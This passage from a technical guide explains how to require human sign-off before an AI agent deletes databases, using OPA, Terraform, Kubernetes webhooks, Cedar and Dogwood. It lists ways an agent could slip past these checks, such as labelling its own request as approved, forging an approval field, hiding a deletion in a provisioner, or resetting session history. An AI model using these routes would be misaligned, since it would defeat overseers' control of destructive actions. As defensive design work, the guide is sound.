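    total := input.runtimeContext.deleted_last_hour + count(input.args.record_ids)
    total <= 100
}

# Calls that may run
outcomes contains allow if input.tool.name in read_tools

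outcomes contains allow if input.tool.name == "delete_records"

outcomes contains allow if {
    input.tool.name in removal_tools
    test_copy
}

# Calls that wait for a person
outcomes contains hold if {
    input.tool.name in removal_tools
    not test_copy
}

outcomes contains hold if {
    input.tool.name == "delete_records"
    not within_limit
}

# Calls that nobody may approve
outcomes contains deny if {
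    input.tool.name in removal_tools
    database.must_keep == true
}

# The most restrictive outcome wins
answers := [
    {"decision": "deny", "reason": "a rule forbids this call"},
    {"decision": "requires-approval", "reason": "destructive action"},
    {"decision": "allow"},
]

default decision := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "no rule covers this call"}

decision := answers[strictest] if {
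    strictest := min(outcomes)
}
```

For the `orders-prod` call, `delete_database` is in the list of removal tools and the inventory doesn't mark the database as a test copy. Only the first hold rule matches, so the set contains 1 and the policy returns `requires-approval`. If the inventory also marked the database `must_keep`, the set would contain 0 and 1, and the policy would deny the call without sending it to a reviewer.

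The rule holds a deletion when facts are missing. If the call names no database, or one that isn't in the inventory, OPA can't establish `test_copy` and the deletion waits. If the application doesn't supply its count of deleted records, OPA can't establish `within_limit`, and even the deletion of a single record waits.

The policy denies any tool it doesn't name, which is stricter than the earlier suggestion to hold every call whose effect the system can't determine. A reviewer would have little basis for judging an unclassified tool, so somebody should classify it first. The agent's shell needs separate treatment.

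The fixed reasons in `answers` are less informative than a separate reason for each rule. An author can collect specific reasons in a second set and join them into one message, so the reviewer learns both that `orders-prod` is in production and that the call skips the final snapshot. OPA 1.17 can also add author-defined labels for the rules that succeeded to each decision's log entry, which helps an administrator trace why a call was held.

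### Testing the rule

OPA includes a test runner, so the organisation can check the policy without running an agent or accessing a database. The `with` keyword replaces the input or the stored data for one evaluation.

```rego
package agent.call_test

import data.agent.call

inventory := {
    "orders-prod": {"environment": "production"},
    "orders-test": {"environment": "test"},
    "audit-test": {"environment": "test", "must_keep": true},
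}

result(tool, args) := r if {
    request := {
        "tool": {"name": tool},
        "args": args,
        "runtimeContext": {"deleted_last_hour": 95},
    }
    r := call.decision.decision with input as request with data.inventory as inventory
}

test_production_waits if {
    args := {"database": "orders-prod", "skip_final_snapshot": true}
    result("delete_database", args) == "requires-approval"
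}

test_test_copy_runs if {
    result("delete_database", {"database": "orders-test"}) == "allow"
}

test_unlisted_waits if {
    result("delete_database", {"database": "orders-new"}) == "requires-approval"
}

test_missing_name_waits if {
    result("delete_database", {}) == "requires-approval"
}

test_deny_beats_allow if {
    result("delete_database", {"database": "audit-test"}) == "deny"
}

test_hundredth_record_runs if {
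    result("delete_records", {"record_ids": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]}) == "allow"
}

test_hold_beats_allow if {
    result("delete_records", {"record_ids": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]}) == "requires-approval"
}

test_unknown_tool_denied if {
    result("rename_database", {"database": "orders-prod"}) == "deny"
}
```

The command `opa test policy.rego policy_test.rego` runs all eight tests. An organisation can run it automatically on every change to the policy and reject any change that fails a test.

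The test for an unlisted database catches the "not equal" mistake. If somebody replaced `not test_copy` with a check that the environment isn't "test", no rule would match `orders-new` and the policy would return deny. The test would then fail because it requires a hold. Without the default line, the AI SDK would have deleted the database after the same edit.

### What the rule can't know by itself

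On its own, the policy meets only the first of the five requirements for the `orders-prod` deletion, which is to recognise the call as destructive. This depends on an accurate inventory and on the call reaching the check.

The policy can make the call wait for a person's approval, but it can't ensure that the approver is someone other than the requester, because the `requires-approval` outcome has no field for who may approve. The application has to identify the approver and check that they are neither the requester nor the engineer who set the task. It could instead pass the names to OPA for comparison, but the result would depend on those names being genuine.

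Limiting the approval to one database and one set of arguments requires a record of what the approver saw. The AI SDK's pause applies to one particular call, which helps while the run is waiting. If the agent makes the request again later, a system outside OPA must have stored the approved version. One line of Rego can then compare the new request with the stored one, and a signature on the record can show that the agent didn't write it.

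Similarly, OPA can read the clock to check the 30-minute limit, but the time of approval has to come from the stored record. A test can replace the clock with a fixed time to check what happens at minute 31.

Single use is the hardest approval requirement for a policy engine to enforce. The rules above compute an answer and change nothing, so evaluating them twice with the same input and data gives the same answer. Even if OPA receives a list of used approvals, two copies of the `orders-prod` request could arrive together, and OPA could treat the approval as unused for both. The system that stores approvals therefore has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step before the deletion runs.

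## Sign-off on infrastructure plans and Kubernetes deletions

In OPA's older use, for infrastructure changes, a person approves a written plan and a program then carries it out. An agent can use the same process by editing the files that describe the organisation's infrastructure and submitting the edit for review, instead of calling `delete_database`.

### What a Terraform plan contains

HashiCorp's Terraform manages cloud resources from such files. It compares the files with its state, a stored record of the resources it manages, and writes a plan of what it would create, change or destroy. It doesn't alter the resources until someone applies the plan.

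Terraform can save the plan to a file and convert it to JSON. If the maintenance agent removes `orders-prod` from the files, the plan would include something like this:

```json
{
  "resource_changes": [{
    "address": "aws_db_instance.orders_prod",
    "type": "aws_db_instance",
    "change": {
      "actions": ["delete"],
      "before": {
        "identifier": "orders-prod",
        "deletion_protection": false,
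        "skip_final_snapshot": true
      },
      "after": null
    }
  }]
}
```

The `before` object holds the database's recorded settings, so the reviewer can see that there would be no final snapshot.

A plan is most useful when the edit doesn't look like a deletion. Terraform can't change some settings on an existing resource, so it destroys the resource and creates a new one. If an agent's one-line edit causes Terraform to replace a database, the new database won't contain the old one's data. The plan lists a replacement as `["delete", "create"]` or `["create", "delete"]`. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* suggests searching the list for "delete", which finds both kinds of replacement as well as plain deletions.

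This Rego rule does that for any database that the inventory doesn't list as a test copy:

```rego
package main

test_copy(db) if data.inventory[db.identifier].environment == "test"

protected(db) if db.deletion_protection == true

guarded contains rc if {
    some rc in input.resource_changes
    rc.type == "aws_db_instance"
    not test_copy(rc.change.before)
}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in guarded
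    "delete" in rc.change.actions
    skip := object.get(rc.change.before, "skip_final_snapshot", "unknown")
    msg := sprintf("destroys %s (skip snapshot: %v)", [rc.address, skip])
}

deny contains msg if {
    some rc in guarded
    protected(rc.change.before)
    not protected(rc.change.after)
    msg := sprintf("removes deletion protection from %s", [rc.address])
}
```

The last rule is needed because Terraform lists switching off deletion protection as an "update", which a search for "delete" would miss.

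### Who may approve the plan

In this policy, `deny` only means that the plan fails the check. The product that runs Terraform determines whether a person can approve the plan anyway, and who that person can be.

Atlantis is an open-source server that runs Terraform from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review. If a plan fails a policy, the policy's owners can approve the plan anyway. According to Atlantis' *Conftest Policy Checking*, one setting controls how many approvals the plan needs, and another can stop the pull request's author from approving it.

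HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* describes two enforcement levels for OPA policies in HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service. An advisory policy only reports a failure. A mandatory policy stops the run, but any user with the "Manage Policy Overrides" permission can let it continue. Neither level is strict enough for the databases marked `must_keep`, whose deletion nobody may approve. Sentinel, HashiCorp's own policy language, has a "hard mandatory" level for this, but an administrator can make a whole policy set overridable, including its hard mandatory policies.

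Spacelift, a commercial service, lets the organisation write the approval rule itself in Rego. The rule receives the planned changes and the reviews so far, and can approve or reject the run. If it does neither, the run stays undecided and waits for more reviews. This version requires two approvals from a team of database owners:

```rego
package spacelift

needs_signoff if input.run.type == "TASK"

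needs_signoff if {
    some change in input.run.changes
    change.action == "deleted"
    change.entity.type == "aws_db_instance"
}

approvers contains approval.session.login if {
    some approval in input.reviews.current.approvals
    "database-owners" in approval.session.teams
}

approve if not needs_signoff

approve if {
    count(approvers) >= 2
    count(input.reviews.current.rejections) == 0
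}
```

The first rule covers tasks, which are one-off commands that someone runs through Spacelift. Without it, a task that deleted the database directly could pass because it has no planned changes to check. Administrators should also read the sample policies before importing them, because several in Spacelift's *Approval policy* let a list of commands run without approval, including `rm -rf /`, a command to delete every file on a machine.

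| | Atlantis | HCP Terraform with OPA | Spacelift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve | The policy's owners | Anyone with the override permission | Users with write access whom the rule accepts |
| Approvals needed | Set by the administrator | One | Set by the rule |
| Can the author approve? | The administrator can prevent it | The documentation describes no restriction | The rule can prevent it |

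Rules that stop authors from approving their own changes don't fully work for agents. In Atlantis, the agent would be the author of the pull request, so Maria, the engineer who set its task, could still approve the deletion. Spacelift's sample rule against self-approval compares the approver with the person who started the run. As Spacelift notes, the rule has no effect on runs that a machine started, because no person is recorded as having started them.

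Requiring approval from two people solves this, because at least one of them must be someone other than Maria. The rule above accepts only members of `database-owners` so that the agent's own account doesn't count. HCP Terraform has no equivalent two-person requirement for OPA policies, so the organisation would have to withhold the override permission from everyone who gives tasks to agents. According to HashiCorp's *Organization permissions*, every member of the organisation's owners team has that permission.

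The agent must not work under the login of someone with this permission either. According to HashiCorp's 2022 documentation for Terraform Enterprise, the self-hosted version, a permitted user can override a failed policy by typing "override" at the command line, and an agent with access to that user's terminal could do the same.

Some settings skip the approval step. If a Spacelift administrator turns on automatic deployment, the approval rule runs on the finished plan only if a separate plan policy issues a warning first. In Atlantis, an administrator who restricts which teams may run commands must also permit the internal `policy_check` command. Otherwise, plans that people request by hand succeed without a policy check.

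### If the infrastructure changes before the plan runs

A reviewer may approve a plan hours after Terraform made it. If the pipeline runs `terraform apply` without the saved plan file, Terraform makes a new plan, as *terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) explains. With the `-auto-approve` option, it applies the new plan without asking anyone. The pipeline should instead apply the saved file, which limits Terraform to the changes the reviewer saw. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* adds that the approval has to identify the plan, so that the pipeline doesn't apply a later one by mistake.

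Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. The state has a serial number that goes up whenever Terraform saves a changed version, and each plan records the serial number of the state it was based on. The two numbers must match exactly when Terraform applies the plan, according to a reply to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum.

Suppose the plan to delete `orders-prod` records serial number 41. At 14:10 another pipeline changes a network in the same state, raising the serial number to 42. An engineer approves the deletion at 14:20, but Terraform refuses to apply the plan because the serial numbers no longer match, and the agent has to submit a new one. The same check prevents the approval from being reused, because deleting the database also changes the state and makes the plan out of date.

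But this check compares the plan only with Terraform's own record, not with the cloud. If an engineer changes the database through the cloud platform's website at 14:10, the serial number stays at 41. According to KodeKloud course notes, Terraform doesn't refresh its record before applying a saved plan, although the apply may fail if the infrastructure has changed. A pipeline can make a second plan just before applying the first and stop if the two differ. But even a new plan wouldn't show that an application had started storing orders in an idle database, because the plan describes the database's settings and not its contents.

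By default, Atlantis discards approvals when someone makes a new plan. Administrators can switch on "sticky" approvals, which survive as long as the policy check reports nothing new. Atlantis checks this by comparing the policy's messages, so if the message were only "destroys a database", an approval to delete `orders-old` could carry over to a new plan that deletes `orders-prod`. The rule above avoids this by including the database's address and snapshot setting in the message.

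The 30-minute limit needs a separate check because the serial number can stay the same for days. The pipeline has to compare the approval time with the current time before it applies the plan.

The pipeline also has to control who can apply the file. HashiCorp's *Command: apply* explains that Terraform treats passing it a saved plan as approval and doesn't prompt for confirmation. An agent with the file and sufficient credentials could therefore apply the plan before anyone had reviewed it. It is safer to give the agent read-only credentials, which still let it make plans, and keep the credentials for applying them in the pipeline.

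### What a plan doesn't show

The main advantage of plan-based approval is that the reviewer can see all planned resource changes before any of them happen. A reviewer approving a single tool call may have to guess what else it would affect.

But an approval covers every change in a plan, so a reviewer might miss one deletion among 40 routine updates. The organisation could require that any plan to delete a production database contain no other changes.

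A plan also doesn't show what a script will do. Terraform files can include a `local-exec` provisioner, a command that Terraform runs on its own machine while applying the plan. An agent could add a resource whose provisioner deletes `orders-prod`, and the plan would show only that resource being created. Atlantis's sample configuration includes a policy set named `deny_local_exec` that needs two approvals to bypass. An organisation that lets agents write Terraform files should have a similar rule.

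The review's biggest limitation is that it covers only changes that go through the pipeline. An agent with its own credentials for the database service can delete `orders-prod` without making a plan.

### Checking deletions in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, can check a deletion without a pipeline. People and programs make changes by sending requests to its API server, which can pass each request to an admission webhook before carrying it out. The webhook is a separate service that allows or rejects the request. Suppose the organisation manages its database through a Kubernetes object named `orders-prod`, and deleting the object also deletes the database. The webhook would receive the deletion request, the requester's identity and the object's current settings.

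Kubernetes' ordinary permissions are too coarse for some of these rules. *Kubernetes Admission Controllers*, from another policy engine, Kyverno, gives the example of restricting who may delete namespaces (named groups of objects) that have a certain label.

Gatekeeper, the OPA project's admission webhook, has two defaults that an administrator has to change before relying on it for deletions, according to Open Policy Agent's *Customizing Admission Behavior*. Gatekeeper doesn't check deletions until someone adds `DELETE` to its list of operations. Its main webhook also fails open, so the API server lets requests through unchecked when Gatekeeper is down. A later audit can normally find objects that broke a rule, but it can't find an object that has already been deleted.

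Kubernetes fails closed by default, but Gatekeeper does not, because a broken webhook that failed closed could block requests across the whole system. A separate fail-closed webhook that handles only database deletions would avoid most of that risk. If it broke, people would be unable to delete databases for a while, but other work could continue.

### Why the webhook can't wait for a person

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* lists a maximum webhook timeout of 30 seconds and a default of 10. The webhook can answer only true or false, optionally with a message. An engineer would usually need more than 30 seconds to notice the request, read it and decide.

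The organisation therefore has to use deny-and-retry, with a separate approval service that stores each approval in a record such as this:

```yaml
operation: DELETE
object: databases/orders-prod
uid: 7c1e0f52-3b7a-4d0e-9a55-2f6f1c8e4b11
skipFinalSnapshot: true
requestedBy: [maintenance-agent, maria]
approvedBy: tom
expires: 2026-10-07T14:50:00Z
```

When the agent tries again, the webhook compares the request and the object's current settings with the record and allows the deletion if everything matches. Kubernetes gives each object a `uid` and doesn't reuse it, so the old approval won't cover another database later created with the name `orders-prod`.

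A simpler design stores the approval as a label on the database object itself. The webhook then allows the deletion if it finds the label. But a maintenance agent often needs permission to edit the objects it looks after, and it could use that permission to approve its own request:

```
kubectl label database orders-prod deletion-approved=true
kubectl delete database orders-prod
```

The webhook would work as written, but the database would be deleted without any person having seen the request. The agent doesn't need to be malicious to add the label itself. If the rejection message includes the name of the missing label, adding it is an obvious next step toward finishing the task.

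Kubernetes warns that if a webhook selects objects by label, users can also avoid the check itself by changing the labels. Similarly, someone who could add an exemption label to a namespace could bypass every Gatekeeper rule there, so Gatekeeper has a second webhook to guard against this.

Only the approval service should be able to create or change approval records, and the agent's account should not be able to change the webhook's configuration. The account should also have no emergency exemptions. A sample configuration in the Kubernetes documentation skips the webhook for users with a permission named `breakglass`. A full cluster administrator has every permission, including that one, so an agent with administrator access could delete `orders-prod` without the request reaching the webhook.

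## Cedar and Dogwood rules that look for an earlier approval

The Kubernetes webhook can't wait for a person, so it checks for an approval that somebody stored before the agent's second attempt. Amazon's policy languages need the same arrangement because they too can only allow or deny a request. Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed and gave to CNCF in late 2025, evaluates each request separately. Dogwood, which AWS released around the end of July 2026, adds rules that can check what the agent did earlier.

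### How Cedar decides

A Cedar rule permits or forbids requests. Its author can limit it to a principal (the caller), an action and a resource, and can add conditions on the context, which holds other facts about the request. A `when` condition must be true for the rule to apply, and an `unless` condition must be false.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete_database", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete_database", resource)
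when { context.must_keep };
```

The first rule permits anyone to delete any database. The second forbids it for databases that the company has to keep.

Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit matches and no forbid does. If each *P* is true when that permit matches, and each *F* when that forbid matches, then:

```
allow = (P1 or P2 or ...) and not (F1 or F2 or ...)
```

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* summarizes this as default deny, forbid wins and no ordering. As in the OPA policy, the most restrictive outcome wins, but Cedar has two outcomes instead of three. Cedar has this method built in, so the policy author doesn't need to write a default line or code to combine the outcomes.

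The formula also shows why a permit can't impose a requirement. Suppose one team writes "permit deletion if someone has approved it" and another writes "permit the maintenance agent to use all database tools". The second rule is enough on its own, so the agent can delete `orders-prod` without approval. The first team should have written "forbid deletion unless someone has approved it", because no later permit can override a forbid.

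If a rule's condition causes an error, for example by reading an argument that the call left out, Cedar drops that rule from the decision. An error in a forbid can therefore allow an action that the rule was meant to block, whereas an error in a permit can only cause too much to be denied. Authors can avoid this by checking that a value exists before reading it.

Cedar keeps no record of past events, so a rule can check whether an engineer has approved a deletion only if another program supplies that fact. Cedar also has no "wait" decision. According to its reference guide, the application checks with Cedar whether a request is authorised, then either performs the operation or returns an error.

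*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) builds both missing parts around Cedar. The system keeps an event log and passes facts from it to Cedar as context. One rule forbids an agent to update a record if the human owner changed it within the last 3,600 seconds and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. Cedar receives only the elapsed time and the score, which the system computes from the log. For the third outcome, certain rules carry an annotation that makes the system escalate the request to a person. As with OPA, the program around Cedar has to wait for that person's decision.

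### Cedar at the AgentCore gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents and connecting them to tools. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator attaches a policy engine to an AgentCore gateway, which checks each tool call against the engine's rules before passing it on.

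In AgentCore's rules, the principal is the authenticated caller, the action is the tool and the resource is the gateway. The database appears only by name, as one of the tool's arguments, which a rule reads as `context.input.database`. A rule can rely on the caller's identity because it comes from a signed login token that the model can't alter. The model writes the arguments, however, so a rule can't treat them as evidence that anything is true.

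When an agent asks for the list of tools, AgentCore's gateway also leaves out any that the rules would deny on every request. A deletion tool that needs approval should stay on the list, since an approved call could succeed.

### Adding the approval before Cedar runs

An administrator can give the gateway a request interceptor, a small program that runs before Cedar and can change the request. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses one to look up a user's location, which Cedar can't do, and add it to the tool's arguments. A Cedar rule then forbids users in the EU from reading individual insurance claims.

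The same method works for sign-off. For `orders-prod`, the interceptor could look up the database in the inventory and the approval in a separate approval store:

```python
args = body["params"]["arguments"]
args.pop("environment", None)      # discard anything the agent
args.pop("approval", None)         # wrote in these two fields

approved = approvals.redeem(caller, args)
args["environment"] = inventory.lookup(args.get("database"))
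args["approval"] = "valid" if approved else "none"
```

The function `redeem` would look for an unexpired approval of this exact call, check that the approver is neither the caller nor the engineer who set the task, and mark the approval as used in the same step. The Cedar rule is then short:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Db___delete_database",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
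)
unless {
  (context.input has environment && context.input.environment == "test") ||
  (context.input has approval && context.input.approval == "valid")
};
```

If either fact is missing, its half of the condition is false. If both are missing, the rule forbids the deletion. AWS's location rule, by contrast, forbids access only when the location is known to be the EU. The sample interceptor labels a user it can't find "UNKNOWN". Neither of the sample's location rules forbids that value, so they don't stop that user from reading individual claims.

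The interceptor has to remove the two fields before setting them because the agent could otherwise send `"approval": "valid"` itself. AgentCore builds its list of valid fields from the tools' descriptions, so the deletion tool may have to declare an `approval` argument before a rule can refer to it. The model would then receive the field in the tool's description and might fill it in like any other argument.

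The arrangement also fails if the interceptor is absent, because the approval field then holds whatever the agent wrote. AWS's deployment script for its sample, for example, temporarily detaches the interceptors from the gateway. An organisation that does the same could first add a rule forbidding all deletions, which AWS says takes effect immediately, and remove it once the interceptor is back.

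This design can meet all five demands, but it relies mainly on the interceptor and the approval store. Cedar ensures that no other permit lets a deletion through without approval, and AgentCore can log each decision. A minor drawback is that the interceptor uses up the approval before Cedar evaluates the call, so if another rule then forbids the deletion, somebody has to approve it again.

### How Dogwood reads earlier events

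Dogwood's policy engine keeps the history itself. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood combines permits and forbids by the same rules. Dogwood adds a `temporal` block, whose conditions refer to earlier events in the same session, a series of calls that share an identifier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that Dogwood turns each such condition into a Cedar context field and fills it in from the history before Cedar decides. This automates a step that He and Yu's system does by hand.

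AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds of event.

| Event | When AgentCore records it | What a rule can compare |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | The policy engine authorises the call | The call's arguments |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The arguments and the tool's output |
| `error` | The policy engine denies the call, or the tool returns an error | The call's arguments |

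AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how calls that the engine denies are recorded. The list above puts them only under `error`, but AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that a limit on `request` events also counts denied calls. An organisation that relies on such a limit should test whether it counts them.

Rules combine these events with four main operators:

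- `formerly within 30m E` is true if event *E* happened in the last 30 minutes.
- `!X since within 30m E` is true if *E* happened in the last 30 minutes and *X* hasn't happened since.
- `count` gives the number of matching events in a period.
- `sum` adds up a numeric argument over the matching events.

The first can establish that an approval exists, and the second that nobody has used it yet.

Rules can also check for earlier error events. In an AWS example, a rule forbids a sensitive call for three minutes after the engine has denied a different one. An organisation could forbid `disable_deletion_protection` for an hour after a failed or refused attempt to delete a database, in case the agent is trying to get around the refusal.

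### The deletion rule in Dogwood

Suppose the gateway offers a tool named `request_approval`, which takes the details of a deletion, asks an engineer, and returns `approved: true` or `approved: false`. The rules for `orders-prod` could then be:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action in [AgentCore::Action::"Db___delete_database",
             AgentCore::Action::"Db___request_approval"],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
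);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Db___delete_database",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
unless temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Db___delete_database"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.database: context.input.database
  }
  since within 30m
  AgentCore::Action::"Db___request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.database: context.input.database,
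    input.skip_final_snapshot: context.input.skip_final_snapshot,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The forbid combines two patterns from AWS's examples, a ban with an exception for approved calls and an approval that works only once. In the braces, `input.database` is the database named in the earlier event, and `context.input.database` is the one in the current call. Requiring them to match ties the approval to `orders-prod`, and the next line does the same for the snapshot setting. Both tools should require these arguments.

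AWS requires the line `eventResource: resource` in every event condition. The resource is the gateway, so the line matches an approval for any database behind that gateway.

The permit rule has to cover both `request_approval` and the deletion. If no rule permitted `request_approval`, the engine would deny the call and record an error instead of the response that the forbid rule checks for.

In the table below, each row is a separate session.

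| Events in the session | Decision on the last deletion |
|---|---|
| Deletion of `orders-prod` without approval | Deny |
| Approval at 14:20, deletion at 14:30 | Allow |
| Approval at 14:20, deletion at 14:51 | Deny |
| Approval for `orders-prod`, deletion of `orders-eu` | Deny |
| Approval to skip the snapshot, deletion that keeps it | Deny |
| Approval, completed deletion, same deletion again | Deny |
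| Approval, completed deletion, new approval, same deletion again | Allow |
| Approval, deletion that returns an error, same deletion again | Allow |
| Approval, two copies of the deletion before either completes | Allow both |

Single use matters even for deleting a database, because the team may restore `orders-prod` from a backup under the same name if the deletion turns out to be a mistake. If the approval were still valid, the agent could delete the restored copy.

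The second-to-last row could be a problem for the same reason. A tool may time out and return an error even though the database service has already accepted the request. The approval then remains usable after the deletion.

### Two deletions at the same time

The last row shows a gap in the single-use rule. The rule counts an approval as used once it finds a `response` event, which AgentCore records shortly after the tool finishes. A second copy of the call still passes if it arrives before that event is recorded.

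InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent may transfer up to $5,000 in total and sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero when each transfer arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third transfer brings the total to $6,000 and the engine denies it.

The author can't simply replace `response` with `request` in the deletion rule, because the history includes the call that the engine is currently evaluating. Each deletion would count as having already used its own approval, and none could ever run. A separate rule can count the requests instead:

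```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Db___delete_database",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long). (
    (count for (t: Timepoint). where (
      formerly within 30m (
        AgentCore::Action::"Db___delete_database"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.database: context.input.database
        } && tp(t)
      )
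    )) == n && n > 1
  )
};
```

The count includes the current call, so the first deletion brings it to 1 and passes, while a second brings it to 2 and is denied. The disadvantage is that the agent can't retry a failed deletion for 30 minutes, even with a new approval.

AWS's statements about denied calls contradict each other, so it is unclear how soon an agent can retry a denied call after approval. Suppose the engine refuses the deletion at 14:10 because nobody has approved it, and an engineer approves it at 14:20. If the refused attempt counts as a request, the agent can't use the approval until 14:40, when that attempt drops out of the count. To avoid this delay, the policy would need a different rule for concurrent calls, or the agent would have to ask for approval before its first attempt.

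### The approval rule in AWS's banking example

It is easy to mix up permits and forbids, and AWS appears to have done so in its own tutorial. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent that trades for a private bank's clients. One of the compliance team's seven requirements is that the advisor give a new approval for each trade over $25,000.

Five of the seven policies are separate permits for the `execute_trade` action. One permits a trade if the agent has looked up the client's profile in the last 24 hours, another if it has fetched a market price in the last 30 seconds, and a third if a running total is below $60,000. A fourth permits trades that are below $25,000 or approved. The fifth concerns contact with the advisor.

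The bank wants every condition to hold. Under Cedar's semantics, which Dogwood shares, any one of the permits is enough, and the tutorial has no forbid to stop the trade. These are three of the results:

| Situation | AWS's expected result | Result under the documented semantics | Permit that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 trade, client profile loaded, no approval | Deny | Allow | Client profile |
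| $15,000 trade, price two minutes old | Deny | Allow | Trade below $25,000 |
| Trade 20 minutes after the last contact with the advisor | Deny | Allow | Contact with the advisor |

AWS's reference documentation requires only that at least one permit applies, and the tutorial says that AgentCore denies by default and that a forbid overrides a permit. But the tutorial also says at one point that a request proceeds "if all policies permit". Most of the rules would do what the bank wants if the engine worked that way.

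The results in the table come from reading the copy of the rules that HKU SPACE's AI Hub republished, not from running the rules on a gateway. AWS's own copy may differ or have changed since.

The rule about contact with the advisor has another error. It is meant to stop the agent from trading when the advisor has been away for more than 15 minutes, but it permits trades *unless* the advisor has interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes. AWS's table beside the rule shows the opposite results. Changing `permit` to `forbid` would produce the results in the table, provided another rule permits trading in general.

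The rule also accepts any approval from the last 24 hours, without comparing the client, the security or the amount. An advisor could approve a $26,000 purchase of one stock, and the agent could use that approval to sell $500,000 of another. Any completed trade also uses up the approval, so if the agent made a routine $5,000 trade after the advisor approved a large one but before carrying it out, the advisor would have to approve the large trade again.

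The bank should start with one general permit for trading and write each demand as a forbid. For approval, that gives:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"execute_trade",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway>"
)
when { context.input.cost > 25000 }
unless temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"execute_trade"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id
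  }
  since within 30m
  AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    input.portfolio_id: context.input.portfolio_id,
    input.stock_symbol: context.input.stock_symbol,
    input.side: context.input.side,
    input.cost: context.input.cost,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

Here `side` means buy or sell, and `order_id` is a number the bank would add to each proposed trade. A $30,000 trade without a matching approval now fails, no matter which permits apply. A small trade doesn't need an approval and doesn't use up one meant for another order.

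AWS's later post on writing Dogwood rules from plain English uses this structure in a rule that forbids refunds over $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge in the last 30 minutes. The agent could still issue several refunds on the same charge within that time, because the supervisor approves the charge and not an amount, and nothing marks the approval as used.

The same post gives a convention that would have prevented the main error in the banking example. A sentence that grants an ability becomes a permit rule, and one that limits an ability becomes a forbid rule. "Large trades need approval" limits an ability, so it becomes a forbid rule. AWS also warns that its automated checks can confirm that a rule is well formed, but not that it matches what its author intended.

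### Who can produce the approval event

Every rule above depends on an approval event. If the agent can create that event itself, it can still carry out the deletion without human sign-off by taking one extra step.

The banking rule looks for a call to `approve_trade` with the argument `status: "approved"`, which the caller sets. The tutorial doesn't list `approve_trade` among its five tools, so it is unclear who may call it. If the agent may call it, and the tool accepts the argument without checking it, the agent can approve its own trades. The refund rule is safer because it checks `output.approved`, which the tool returns and the agent can't set.

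Letting only a second person call the approval tool doesn't solve this problem in AgentCore. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* explains that the gateway identifies a session by its ID and the caller's authenticated identity together. If Tom, the second engineer, called the tool under his own login, the gateway would record his approval in a separate history, even if he sent the same session ID. The rule for the agent's deletion would never find it.

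However, Maria's approval could count. If she starts the task through AgentCore, the platform passes her identity and session ID to the agent's tool calls. A call she makes herself in that session is recorded in the same history as the agent's calls. If people approved actions by calling a tool directly, approval from the engineer who set the task would therefore count and anyone else's would not, which is the reverse of the second demand. AWS also lists no event field that distinguishes Maria's own call from one the agent made under her identity.

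If the gateway didn't require authentication, Tom's call would be in the same history, but so would the calls of anyone else who used that session ID. AWS describes temporal rules on a gateway without authentication as advisory only.

The deletion rule uses the better design, in which the agent calls `request_approval` and the tool gets Tom's answer through a separate channel. The event then belongs to the agent's session, but its output depends on Tom. The tool has to identify him through his own login, check that he isn't Maria, and show him the exact arguments the agent sent, since the rule will compare those.

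The tool must report each approval only once. Tom may take longer to answer than the connection can stay open, so the agent will probably have to call the tool again to get the result. If the tool returned `approved: true` every time, the agent could delete `orders-prod`, call again, and receive a second approval event, which Dogwood would treat as new. The agent could repeat this for any number of deletions, though Tom had approved only one.

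The 30-minute limit has a similar problem. Dogwood counts from when AgentCore records the tool's response, not from when Tom decided. If he approves at 14:20 and the agent collects the answer at 15:10, the rule would allow the deletion until 15:40. The tool should return `approved: false` for an approval that has expired.

Dogwood in AgentCore can't establish that two people approved. AWS offers a rule that requires at least two matching events, but warns that `count` doesn't check whether they came from different callers, so Tom could satisfy the rule by approving twice. According to InfoQ, the open-source language has an operator for counting different values, though AWS's AgentCore documentation lists only `count` and `sum`. Counting different callers wouldn't help anyway, because all events in an authenticated session have the same caller. The approval tool would have to collect both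 decisions and return `true` only when two different people have agreed.

### Sessions and other limits

The program that calls the gateway chooses the session ID, and a new ID starts an empty history. This is harmless for the approval rule, because an agent that switches sessions loses its approval and the engine denies the deletion. But switching also resets the count used to enforce a limit, which is a serious problem. A count based on the AI SDK's `messages` likewise restarts with each run.

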